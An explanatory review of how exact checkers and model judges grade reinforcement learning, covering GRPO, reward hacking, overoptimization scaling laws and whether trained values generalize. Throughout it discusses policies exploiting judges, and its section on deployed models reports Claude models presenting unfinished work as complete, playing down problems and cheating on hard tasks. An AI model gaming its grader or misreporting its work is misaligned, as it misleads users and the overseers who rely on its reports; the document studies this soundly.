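# Exact checkers, model judges and how well trained values generalize

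## How checkers and judges turn behaviour into reward

A large language model learns in two broad phases. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next token (a word or part of one) across trillions of tokens of text, which gives it knowledge and fluency but no settled way of behaving. Post-training then shapes how the model uses that knowledge and fluency. Much of post-training is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, a grader scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. Researchers call the model being trained the policy because training changes its rule for producing responses.

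For mathematics and code, the grader is usually a checker, a program that compares an answer with a key, runs tests or verifies a proof. Nobody has written such a program for honesty or caution, so developers grade those with a judge, which is a model. A judge can grade almost anything, but it makes the kinds of mistakes that models make. If the model being trained learns those mistakes, the values it learns from judges might be less dependable than the skills it learns from checkers.

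### From scores to updates

Many current training recipes use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). One round goes like this:

1. The policy writes a group of $G$ responses to the same prompt.
2. The grader gives each response $i$ a reward $r_i$.
3. The algorithm converts each reward into an advantage $A_i$, which measures how far the response beat or missed the average of its own group.
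4. It then changes the model's parameters so that the tokens of responses with positive advantage become likelier and those of responses with negative advantage become less likely.

The advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s},$$

where $\bar r$ is the group's average reward and $s$ is the standard deviation of its rewards, a measure of how widely they spread.

Suppose the policy makes eight attempts at a hard problem and the checker accepts one. The rewards are a single 1 and seven 0s, with a mean of 0.125 and a sample standard deviation of about 0.354. The accepted response has an advantage of (1 − 0.125)/0.354, or about +2.47, and each of the others has an advantage of about −0.35. The update therefore favours the accepted response strongly and disfavours each rejected response slightly. Later in training, when seven attempts in eight pass, each success gets about +0.35 and the one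 failure gets about −2.47. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group.

*OR Else* (2026) points out that the exact figures depend on convention. Dividing by eight instead of seven when calculating the standard deviation gives +2.65 and −0.38. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) does not divide by the standard deviation, which gives +0.875 and −0.125. The signs stay the same in every version.

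The formula does not account for whether the accepted response was any good. A response still gets +2.47 if it reached the right number through two errors that cancelled out, or if it was accepted because the program that extracts answers misread it. A correct response rejected for its unexpected format still gets −0.35. Gupta and Joshi (2026) note in *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies of grader error, that GRPO amplifies whatever the grader accepts, including mistakes.

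Most versions of the training objective also contain a brake. *Tulu 3* (2024), an open post-training recipe that introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards", writes the objective as

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[v(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\text{KL}\big[\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big],$$

where $v(x,y)$ is the reward for response $y$ to prompt $x$. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence in the second term measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, usually the one from which training started, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. Developers already used this objective for learning from human feedback. The *Tulu 3* team kept it and put a checker where the judge had been.

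The KL term also gives a rough measure of optimization pressure, meaning how far training pushes the policy from its starting point towards higher reward. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) says the KL penalty exists because designers build or train a judge on responses from the starting policy, and the judge's scores are most trustworthy near that policy. The penalty also limits how much the policy can learn, so some recent recipes drop it when a rule computes the reward. *DeepSeek-V3.2* likewise reports that a weak KL penalty, or none, can work better for mathematics. The choice of grader therefore affects how much optimization pressure developers are willing to apply, as well as which behaviour they reward.

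### Three checkers

The simplest checker compares the policy's final answer with a key and ignores the reasoning before it. The policy is prompted to put the answer in a fixed place, such as a box, so that the program can extract it and normalize the notation. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero on such rewards, together with test suites for code and a reward for following the required format, which had the same weight as the accuracy reward. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that training used 16 responses to each question and ran for 10,400 steps, and that the model's score on the 2024 questions of AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

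Unit tests grade code by running it. A test supplies an input and the expected output, and the program passes if it produces that output on every test in the suite. A program that passes may still be wrong on inputs that no test covers.

Proof verification is the strictest of the three. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), a small model learned to write code in Dafny, a programming language whose verifier tries to prove that the code meets a formal specification. A response earned 1.0 if it built, verified and passed some anti-cheating checks, 0.1 if it built and passed those checks but did not verify, and 0 otherwise. The anti-cheating checks were needed because Dafny allows statements such as `assume false`, which let the verifier prove anything.

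Gupta and Joshi observe that Lean, a widely used proof language, certifies that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement captures the problem its author had in mind. This difference between what the tests or criteria require and what the designer wants is the specification gap, and it remains even when grading is perfect.

### Two judges

A reward model is a network that learns to give each response a single number. Its training data are comparisons: two responses to the same prompt and a label for the preferred one. The usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, ties scores to preferences through

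$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(R(x,y_1) - R(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

When two responses have equal scores, a labeller is equally likely to prefer either one. If one response leads by one point, the chance that the labeller prefers it is 73%, and with a three-point lead it is 95%. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), an early and influential use of the method, describes the difference in scores as the log odds of a human preference. Training minimizes $-\log\sigma(R(x,y_w)-R(x,y_l))$, where $y_w$ is the response the labeller chose and $y_l$ the one they rejected. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding five points to every score does not change the loss. This suits GRPO, which removes any such constant when it subtracts the group average.

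The reward model learns to predict a labeller's choice, which is not the same as measuring honesty or usefulness. The labeller can also be a model. For the helpfulness reward model in *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek had one of its earlier models compare each pair of responses four times, shuffling their order to cancel a bias towards one position. It also kept the preferred and rejected responses at similar lengths so that the reward model would not learn to give answers higher scores just for being long. This produced 66,000 pairs. For safety, the company trained a separate reward model on single responses labelled safe or unsafe.

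The other kind of judge is a language model that reads a response against a rubric, a written list of weighted criteria. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, compute the reward as

$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j\, c_j(x,y)}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j},$$

where $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$ and $c_j$ is 1 if the judge finds that the response meets it and 0 if not. They gave essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3, and "pitfalls" (mistakes the response should avoid) 0.9.

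A hypothetical rubric for a question about chest pain has one essential criterion (the response tells the patient to seek emergency care), two important ones, one optional one and one pitfall, with weights that add up to 3.6. A response that omits the emergency advice but meets everything else scores 2.6/3.6, or 0.72. A terse response that gives the advice and avoids the pitfall, but does nothing more, scores 1.9/3.6, or 0.53. If both are in the same group, training favours the response without the emergency advice. The weights cause this, since the judge made no mistake. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) identifies this kind of compensation, in which easy criteria make up for a missed critical one, as something the policy can exploit.

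In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) distinguish two problems. A judge can credit a criterion that the response does not meet, and a rubric can omit or undervalue something that matters. A better judge directly helps only with the first problem.

Gunjal and colleagues also point out that an exact checker is a special case of their formula, a rubric with one criterion of weight one. On this view, the checkers and the rubric judge differ in how many criteria they use and in whether a fixed procedure or a model's reading of the text decides if each criterion is met.

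### Proxy reward, true reward and reward hacking

The number that any of these graders produces is a proxy reward. The true reward is the score the designer intended, which for most purposes nobody can compute. A false positive is a bad response that earns reward, and a false negative is a good response that the grader rejects. For accept-or-reject graders, Gupta and Joshi write the two error rates as

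$$\rho^+ = P(\tilde r = 1 \mid r^* = 0), \qquad \rho^- = P(\tilde r = 0 \mid r^* = 1),$$

with $\tilde r$ the proxy reward and $r^*$ the true one. The rates vary a great deal between graders, and it also matters whether the policy can learn to trigger an error at will.

Reward hacking is raising the proxy reward without raising the true reward. Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov (2022) gave the first formal treatment in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They call a proxy unhackable if changing the policy in a way that increases the expected proxy reward can never decrease the expected true reward. Over the set of all stochastic policies, this holds only if one of the two rewards is constant, and a policy can't learn anything from a constant reward. When the choice is limited to a finite set of policies, unhackable proxies exist even when neither reward is constant. Proxies therefore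 normally leave some room for hacking, and what matters in practice is whether training produces a policy that exploits it.

When DeepSeek trained a policy against its helpfulness reward model, the reward kept climbing while the policy's performance on Codeforces, a site for programming contests, went down. DeepSeek therefore used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final training stage. Training against checkers can also do harm. The *Tulu 3* team trained on verifiable rewards and found that scores averaged over all their evaluations typically fell as the policy moved further from its starting point.

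### Capabilities, values and generalization

A capability is something the policy can do when a task calls for it, such as factoring a polynomial or finding a bug. A value, as used here, is a tendency to choose one kind of action over others that the policy could equally well take. If a model correctly identifies a user's business plan as hopeless but praises it anyway, the fault lies in its values rather than its capabilities. Typical targets of value training are truthfulness, fairness, risk awareness and corrigibility (roughly, readiness to accept correction). Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI trained all four in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026).

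*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes an old example of a game-playing agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run right instead of seeking the coin. It had gained the capability to get through the level but had learned the wrong goal. The reward was accurate every time, but it never distinguished between the two goals because both led to the coin.

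Training of either kind can fail to generalize in two ways. One is narrow generalization, where the trained behaviour does not appear in new kinds of situation. Researchers look for this by testing the policy on fresh prompts like those in training and then on prompts unlike them (out-of-distribution prompts). Jagadeesh and colleagues did this by mixing 5% value-training data into an ordinary reinforcement learning run and comparing the result with a model that had the same starting point and computing budget but none of that data. A narrow value would show up as a clear gain over the comparison model on familiar kinds of prompt and little or no gain on others. The same test works for a capability. *DeepSeekMath* used questions from only two mathematics datasets for reinforcement learning and counted every other benchmark as out-of-domain.

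Generalization is brittle if the behaviour appears in new situations but breaks down under pressure. An honest model might keep its answer in an unfamiliar setting until the user objects for the third time, or until it gets further training on an unrelated task. To test for brittleness, researchers measure the behaviour, apply adversarial prompts or more training, and measure it again. A policy can pass either test and fail the other.

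Developers often use the same algorithm to train against checkers and judges. *DeepSeek-V3.2* combines reasoning, agent tasks and alignment with human preferences in a single GRPO stage. Rules score the reasoning and agent tasks, and a rubric judge scores general tasks. *Ministral 3* (2026) runs GRPO on mathematics, code and visual reasoning, then applies the same recipe to general chat, where the reward is the fraction of criteria that a judge finds the response meets. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) keeps GRPO for its specialist models but replaces the mixed stage with distillation (training one model to imitate others). It also replaces conventional reward models with a policy that grades responses against rubrics itself.

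When the algorithm is the same, the grader is an obvious possible cause of any difference in how capabilities and values generalize, but it is seldom the only thing that differs. R1-Zero had 10,400 steps of training on rule-based rewards, while R1 had 400 with preference rewards in the mix, so comparing what each kind of training achieved would confuse the quality of the reward with the amount of training. The subject matter also differs, since a sum has the same right answer wherever it appears, while what caution requires changes from case to case. The split between checkers and judges also doesn't match the split between capabilities and values. Gunjal and colleagues used a judge to train medical and scientific reasoning, and *Tulu 3* used programs to check whether responses followed instructions about their form. Because of this overlap, an experimenter can change the grader while keeping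 the task the same, and test whether a more exact grader produces behaviour that generalizes further and is more robust.

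## The view that noisy judges make values brittle

One view holds that a more exact grader would do just that. Values break more easily than skills, on this view, because developers train values against graders that a policy can learn to fool. Its holders differ in emphasis, but put together their argument runs like this:

1. A checker's verdict stays close to its target. A program that passes a good set of tests usually works.
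2. Reinforcement learning searches for responses that the grader accepts, and it has no other access to what the designer wants.
3. A judge's verdict stays close to the target only on familiar kinds of response. Optimization pressure moves the policy away from those, and the judge's scores part from the true reward.
4. The policy therefore learns to satisfy the judge.
5. During training, satisfying the judge and having the intended value mostly produce the same behaviour. In new situations they come apart, and the policy keeps the habit of satisfying the judge.

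The support for these steps is uneven. Researchers have measured how judges' scores diverge from the true reward and have a fair amount of theory about why. They know much less about what a policy retains after training in which it exploited a judge.

### Why the world corrects beliefs and not goals

The oldest part of the view is a 2022 argument that many AI safety researchers know as "reality hits back". If a system believes that a bridge will carry twenty tonnes when it will carry only ten, its predictions will be wrong, and training on those errors corrects the belief. Because many tasks depend on the same facts and the same ways of reasoning, a correction made on one task tends to help on others.

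A system can understand the world very well and still pursue the wrong goal, because a wrong goal need not cause any failed predictions. If the wrong goal leads to the same behaviour as the right one in every training situation, both earn the same reward, and training does not push the system from one to the other.

The argument also covers human graders, who make systematic mistakes when they rate responses, such as trusting a confident tone. A model that learns to predict their ratings does best if it learns the mistakes too. A policy that maximizes the predicted rating will then drift towards the cases that people get wrong.

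This argument seems to fit the split between checkers and judges. Code either crashes or runs, whatever anyone thinks of it, while a judge of honesty has only its reading of the text. But the argument supports only a limited conclusion about graders, because its proponents also hold that even an exact and simple reward need not produce a system that aims at that reward. Their standard example is evolution, which selected humans strictly and without error for passing on their genes, yet produced a species that invented contraception. The agent that learned to run right instead of seeking the coin is a smaller example.

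A better judge fixes false rewards, but it doesn't help when a true reward fits several goals. Someone who accepts the whole 2022 argument should therefore expect goals to generalize worse than skills even with a perfect checker for honesty. The view that noisy judges make values brittle needs evidence that grading errors make values generalize worse than they would under accurate grading.

### Karpathy's contrast with Go

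Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, made the case about grading errors directly in *RLHF is just barely RL* (August 2024). He compared reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model against a reward model, with the training of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which played games and learned from whether it won. Karpathy then imagined training AlphaGo with RLHF. Labellers would pick which of two board positions they liked better. A network would learn to imitate this "vibe check" from perhaps 100,000 comparisons, and AlphaGo would then learn to reach positions that the network scored highly.

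Karpathy gave two reasons why this would fail. Positions that people like are not always winning positions, so the target is slightly wrong from the start. Much worse, the search would soon find strange positions, unlike any in the comparisons, that the network happened to score very highly. Researchers call such inputs adversarial examples. A language model might similarly learn to answer many prompts with "The the the the the the". Developers can add that response to the reward model's training data with a low score, but the policy will find another. Karpathy concluded that developers can train against a reward model for only a few hundred or a few thousand steps.

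In an October 2025 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Karpathy extended the argument to language models that act as judges. He described a training run in which a judge graded solutions to mathematics problems and the reward suddenly jumped to its maximum. The solutions began sensibly and then turned into "dhdhdhdh", but the judge gave them full marks. Karpathy guessed that training against such a judge might work for 10 or 20 steps but not for 100 or 1,000.

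The story is a good example of how a judge can fail, but Karpathy named no model or judge, so nobody can tell how typical it is. His step counts are rules of thumb, and experiments that vary the strength of a rubric judge are a better guide to how long such training can last. Karpathy thought repeated patching would probably make adversarial examples harder to find.

He also conceded that RLHF is useful on balance. People who could not write a good poem can often pick the best of several, so comparisons use a skill that written demonstrations don't. And a reward model strong enough to detect invented facts can penalize them, which trains the policy not to guess. So a flawed judge can still train something close to honesty, at least where its scores are reliable.

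Part of Karpathy's 2024 post was soon out of date. He wrote that nobody had convincingly shown "actual" reinforcement learning on a language model in an open domain at scale. By December 2025, in a review that Willison (2025) excerpts, he described training on verifiable rewards as the major new stage of that year. This training used puzzles in mathematics and code, where programs can check the answer. It did not resolve his questions about open-ended tasks, such as how to grade a joke or a summary.

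### The overoptimization law

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, the OpenAI researchers Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first careful measurement of how fast a judge's score diverges from the true reward, using models from the GPT-3 generation. Asking people to rate responses at every stage of training would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one it scored higher as better. The researchers trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They then optimized a policy against each proxy and tracked the gold model's score, which stood in for the true reward.

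The gold score rose, reached a peak and fell, while the proxy score went on rising. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\text{KL}\big[\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{init}}\big]},$$

where $d$ measures how far the policy $\pi$ has moved from its starting point $\pi_{\text{init}}$, and $R$ is the gain in gold score since the start. The constants $a$ and $b$ come from fitting the curve to data. Loosely, $a$ reflects how much the policy gains from following the judge, and $b$ reflects how much it loses by exploiting the judge.

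The peak lies where the slope, $a - b\log d - b$, is zero:

$$d^* = e^{\,a/b-1}, \qquad R(d^*) = b\,d^*.$$

With $a = 1$ and $b = 0.5$, which are invented round numbers, the gold score peaks at 1.36 when $d = e$, or about 2.72. That is a KL divergence of 7.4 nats (the unit when the logarithms are natural). By $d = 7.39$, or about 55 nats, the gain is gone, and further training leaves the policy worse than it was at the start. If a more robust judge lowers $b$ to 0.4, the peak rises to 1.79 and moves to $d = 4.48$, or 20 nats. A modest improvement in the judge therefore allows nearly three times as much KL divergence before the policy starts to get worse. In the experiments, larger proxy models had about the same $a$ and a steadily smaller $b$.

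The researchers also tested best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. For this method, the curve was $d(a - bd)$. They chose this formula using results for $n$ up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results for $n$ up to 60,000.

Two findings complicate the usual picture. A KL penalty worked like early stopping. It halted the policy sooner on the same curve but did not raise the gold score at a given distance, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings. A policy with 6 billion parameters also reached its peak gold score at almost the same distance as one with 1.2 billion, so the larger policy did not exploit the judge any sooner.

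### Why random error is not enough

Gao and colleagues also worked out what would happen if the judge's only fault were random error. Let the proxy score be $\hat X = X + Z$, where $X$ is the true reward and $Z$ is independent noise. If both have a normal distribution with mean zero, then

$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid \hat X = \hat x] = \hat x\,\frac{\text{Var}(X)}{\text{Var}(X)+\text{Var}(Z)}.$$

If the noise varies as much as the true reward, each extra point of proxy reward brings half a point of true reward on average. Training against such a judge is inefficient, but it never makes the policy worse. The fall in the gold score must have another cause, and Gao and colleagues attribute most of it to the policy producing outputs unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, a reward model might learn from its data that longer answers are better, which is true up to a point, and then reward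 the policy for writing answers far longer than that.

"Noisy" is therefore a slightly misleading word for the judges in this argument, because the damage comes from exploitable error. Developers can repair some of that damage by collecting new comparisons on the policy's latest responses and training a new reward model. Gao and colleagues calculated the effect of doing this $k$ times, assuming that $a$ and $b$ stay fixed and that distances add up. The gold score becomes $d(a - b\log d + b\log k)$, which puts the peak $k$ times further out and makes it $k$ times as high. They expected this to fail for large $k$, but it shows that Karpathy's endless supply of adversarial examples need not make patching futile.

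The experiment left out some of the problems with real judges. Its gold model was itself a reward model, so the experiment could not capture the difference between what labellers choose and what they actually want. The researchers also thought their policies were too weak to manipulate a judge deliberately, and cautioned that stronger ones might not follow the trend.

### How much pressure the data can support

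*Scaling Laws* had no clean rule for how the peak depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supplied one. In their mathematical model, the true rewards of possible responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. With $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$, the gain in true reward is at most

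$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $p$ is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Whichever of the two terms is smaller sets the limit. Once $K$ exceeds the term with the data in it, more optimization cannot raise the limit, and it risks lowering the true reward.

Because of the logarithm, collecting more data helps only a little. With $p = 1$, 600 comparisons allow a gain of at most 3.8$\sigma$ and 300,000 allow at most 5.2$\sigma$, so 500 times as much data raises the maximum gain by about 37%. The KL budget the data can support also grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

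Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. The best gold score grew about as slowly as the formula predicts, even when noise changed 33.6% of the labels. This is further evidence that random mistakes are not the main danger. The exact shape of the curve is less certain, because a logarithm fitted slightly better than its square root for the smallest proxy with noisy labels. The researchers only selected and reweighted responses from a fixed policy, and left policy training for later work.

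The problem may not depend on having a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined methods that skip the reward model and train the policy directly on preference comparisons. With GPT-4's preferences as a stand-in for the true reward, the formula from 2022 also fit these methods well, although a quadratic in $d$ fit about equally well. Performance still rose and then fell without a judge in the training loop, which suggests that some of the trouble comes from learning from limited preference data, with or without a reward model.

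The best technical support for the view is that a judge built from preferences can be optimized against only to a limited extent, and that limit is hard to raise. A checker that compares an answer with a correct key has no such limit, because it wasn't inferred from a sample of comparisons.

### When a KL penalty cannot help

The usual defence against a flawed judge is to keep the policy near its starting point. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that this defence can fail completely. (Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.) They write the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error, and ask how often the error is extreme. An error is heavy-tailed if the chance that it exceeds $t$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential as $t$ grows, as it does for insurance losses or stock market crashes.

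A numerical example shows why this matters. Suppose that an ordinary response has an error above $t$ with probability $1/t^3$. Now change the policy so that a fraction $5/t$ of its responses have errors that large, and leave the rest alone. Those few responses add more than 5 to the average proxy reward, and the KL cost depends on $t$:

- At $t = 1{,}000$, the policy produces an extreme response once in 200 attempts, at a cost of about 0.07 nats.
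- At $t = 1{,}000{,}000$, it does so five times in a million, at a cost of about 0.00014 nats.

The same gain requires less KL divergence as the errors get more extreme, so no KL penalty, however strict, rules it out. Nearly all responses stay as they were, so the true reward hardly changes. If the chance of an extreme error fell exponentially, as $e^{-t}$, the same gain would require about 5 nats in both cases, and the penalty could limit it. Kwa and colleagues show that weakening the penalty can raise the true reward indefinitely when the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit.

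They then looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The scores looked mostly light-tailed, with one ambiguous case when the larger model scored random tokens. A search for adversarial inputs also found little: a policy that used the best one 1% of the time would have moved about 13 nats to gain less than 0.03 in reward. The catastrophic case is proven to be possible. They did not find it in either model, but they could search only a tiny part of the input space.

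A bounded reward rules out the heavy-tail problem. Checkers usually give 0 or 1, and rubric scores like those Gunjal and colleagues use lie between 0 and 1, so a rare response can never add much to the average. But a policy can still exploit a rubric judge in ordinary ways. Karpathy's judge gave "dhdhdhdh" full marks, the most it could give, and the policy could produce that response every time.

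If the tested reward models are light-tailed, the fall in gold score in the 2022 experiments needs another explanation. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the errors depend on the true reward. They describe a judge that scores very good and very bad responses exactly but makes large random errors, averaging zero, on middling ones. The highest scores go mostly to middling responses whose errors happen to be large and positive, so selecting for ever higher scores never gets the policy beyond middling quality. A judge can therefore be unbiased and light-tailed but still be a poor training target. Predicting the effect of training against a judge requires knowing which responses it gets wrong as well as how often it is wrong.

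### Overselling and cheating in deployed models

Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026) gives the fullest recent account of what this might look like in practice. Ryan Greenblatt, the AI safety organization's chief scientist, wrote it after using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 for long, difficult projects. The models often stopped early and presented the work as finished, played down problems, and sometimes cheated without making this clear. This happened mostly on large tasks and on tasks that a program could not easily check.

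Greenblatt once asked Opus 4.5 to convert a codebase to asynchronous operation, in which a program can do other work while it waits. The model added asynchronous versions of most functions but left the code using the old ones, and described this in its summary as an "additive approach". The existing tests passed because nothing they covered had changed. When Greenblatt asked whether it had done the conversion, it replied that it had not. He also saw Opus 4.6 cheat well over half the time on some kinds of very hard task with no clean automatic grading. When he had other models review the work, they often accepted the flattering write-ups unless he told them exactly what sort of cheating to look for.

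Greenblatt's main explanation is close to the argument above. He expects the cause is mostly poor incentives in reinforcement learning, which come from how developers grade hard-to-check tasks. If a grader cannot easily detect that part of a task is missing, a policy can score higher by skipping the difficult part and writing a confident summary than by attempting it and visibly failing.

The evidence for that explanation is indirect. It comes mainly from Greenblatt's own experience, backed by impressions from others, and he notes that his way of working probably brings out these faults more than typical use does. He had no access to the training runs, so he could not compare a model trained with a weak grader against one trained with a better grader. He is unsure how much of the problem would remain if Anthropic fixed the incentives in its existing training tasks, and he says some of it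 may come from bad generalization.

Some of the causes he himself suggests also don't involve judges. He suspects that the models avoid thorough end-to-end tests because failing tests were associated with low reward in training, and that they rush to finish because training penalized length or because responses that ran out of room failed. Tests and length limits are exact rules, so if training on them led the models to hide failures or stop early, the reward encouraged the wrong behavior without any judge making a mistake.

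Greenblatt thought there was about a 70% chance that the faults would be greatly reduced within a year, and about a 45% chance that they would be virtually eliminated, on tasks as hard for future models as his were for Opus. But he thought similar behaviour would very likely persist on work where even experts disagree about quality.

The year runs until April 2027, and the early signs are mixed. Opus 4.6 left tasks badly unfinished less often than Opus 4.5, largely because it could hold more text in its context. It also cheated more, though Greenblatt had started giving it tasks that tend to elicit cheating. Anthropic described the next model, Mythos Preview, as its best aligned by a wide margin. Greenblatt, relying only on Anthropic's published reports, guessed that the improvement was real but not huge, and noted that the model still cheated on about 20% of impossible tasks even when clearly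 told not to. In August, on the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Ryan Greenblatt*, he and the host debated whether reward hacking like that in a recent incident involving OpenAI and the model-sharing platform Hugging Face would lead much more capable systems to seize power.

### From exploiting a judge to a general motive

The argument so far explains how policies come to exploit judges. For values to go wrong in new situations, the policy must also learn something that transfers to them, and this is the least supported step in the argument. Policies could learn very different things from exploiting a judge. The policy that wrote "dhdhdhdh" had learned a trigger for one judge. In a conversation about someone's medical results, the same habit would produce gibberish, which is a failure but hardly a dishonest one. A policy that has learned to write summaries that hide missing work has a habit that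 transfers more easily, since such summaries would mislead almost any reader. A policy that had learned to seek approval from whoever might be grading would be more worrying still.

Greenblatt places current models in the middle. He describes a fairly general drive to look successful, which he calls "apparent-success-seeking", but he considers the idea speculative and thinks much of the behaviour comes from a jumble of habits that did well in training. A commenter on *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, who works at an AI company, puts more weight on habits. The commenter accepts that the faults are real and more common than they had thought, but sees them as learned heuristics. In their view, current models do not study the training process in order to game it, do not pursue harmful goals across many contexts, and generally admit mistakes when asked. Models with a settled motive to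 deceive their graders would probably behave differently in all three respects.

Greenblatt agreed with much of this, but thought some OpenAI models had gamed their training with moderate competence. He also said that learned behaviours had been narrower and more tied to their context than he had expected from models this capable. This weakens the last step of the argument, because a policy that exploits a judge on research tasks may behave straightforwardly elsewhere. But if bad habits stay close to the situations that rewarded them, the same may be true of good values, and the cause would be how these models learn rather than errors in the judge.

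Weak judges could also make values brittle without any motive being involved. The true reward eventually falls during training against a judge, so developers have good reason to stop early, as DeepSeek did with R1. A value that gets little training might then give way under pressure because the policy never learned it thoroughly. This explanation relies only on the parts of the argument that researchers have measured and on the assumption that more training makes a value sturdier.

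If exploitation teaches a general motive, training for longer against the same weak judge should make behaviour worse even in settings that the judge never graded. If the problem is too little training, a better judge should help mainly by letting developers train for longer, and two policies with equal amounts of training should be about equally robust. None of the experiments on overoptimization can distinguish between these explanations, because they only score the policy's responses to the kind of prompt it was optimized on.

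## The view that values generalize despite imperfect judges

The opposite view is that values should generalize further than skills, even if the judge that trains them makes mistakes. Its best-known statement, from May 2024, responds to a common claim in AI safety that capabilities generalize further than alignment (a system's tendency to pursue what its designers want). It was inspired by a passing conjecture in a paper on RLHF that reward models usually generalize better than the policies they train. Others had already reached similar conclusions. Mowshowitz (2023), in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn*, quotes Pope's expectation that alignment techniques will mostly keep working when capabilities jump.

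### Why judging might be easier than doing

Checking a proof usually takes much less work than finding one, and proponents think the same is true of values, since most people can tell whether an outcome would be good but few could bring it about. Byrnes (2025) criticizes the argument in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* but illustrates it well with the example that he has no idea how to make a super-plague and already opposes making one. If people can give an AI preferences at all, they can give it preferences about things nobody yet knows how to do.

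Proponents add that people write about values constantly, so a language model learns a great deal about them in pretraining, before any judge scores it. They also argue that a judge can treat anything it is unsure about as bad, whereas a policy has to act well under uncertainty. This caution helps only if the judge is unsure where it is wrong, and that was not true of Karpathy's judge.

They also argue that a reward model is often just a small layer on top of a language model. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because the layer reads the internal state of the whole language model, which does most of the computation. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) offer better evidence in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*. They trained one summarization policy directly on human preferences. For another, they fitted a reward model to the same preferences, used it to rank 25 new summaries of each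 text, and trained the policy on the best and worst. The second policy did better, although a reward model cannot contain more information about human preferences than the data it was fitted to.

Swamy and colleagues' explanation is that the rule for recognizing a good summary is simpler than the rule for writing one, so a model learns it better from the same data. In a maze, for example, a judge needs to learn only that routes that reach the goal without crossing a wall are better than all others, while a policy needs to learn which way to turn at every cell. Consistent with this, a reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries about as well as one the same size as the policy. But they also warn that neither reward models nor policies seem to generalize very well out of distribution.

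In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared two kinds of judge built from the same language models and preference data. One had its own scoring layer, and the other scored each response by how much more likely training had made it. The judge with its own layer was usually more accurate on reworded or translated responses, but it had no such advantage on mathematics and code, which were new subjects for both. The argument about values depends on judges that can handle new subjects as well as new wording.

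The same researchers trained the second sort of judge to recognize Hamiltonian cycles, routes that visit every point in a network once and return to the start. It was 99.3% accurate on new networks, yet the underlying model could not produce a single correct route. A model can therefore learn to judge something without learning to do it. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) applies this by training models on their own rubric-based comparisons of open-ended responses. The trained model beat its starting version in 54.6% of comparisons at 0.6 billion parameters and 75.2% at 14 billion, so the benefit seems to grow with model size, at least for writing quality.

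### Judges facing newer models

Judges that generalize well should stay accurate when they grade better models. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with olympiad-style mathematics problems. Each judge saw a correct and an incorrect solution by the same model and had to pick the correct one. The judges trained on solutions from older models, which solved 17% to 26% of the problems, and then graded newer models, which solved 42% to 50%. All nine judges (three base models, each trained in three ways) did 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points worse on the newer models' solutions.

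Judges seem to do best on the kind of response they trained on. When Singh and colleagues trained judges on the newer models' solutions instead, eight of the nine did worse on the older models' solutions than on the newer ones. Stronger models' mistakes may also be harder to spot, but that probably doesn't explain all of the accuracy lost on newer solutions. Training on newer solutions raised accuracy on them by 0.3 to 7.6 points, so developers can recover some of the loss by keeping the judge up to date.

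Nearly every judge was less accurate on new questions than on new answers to questions from its training data, and the largest drop was 10.2 points.

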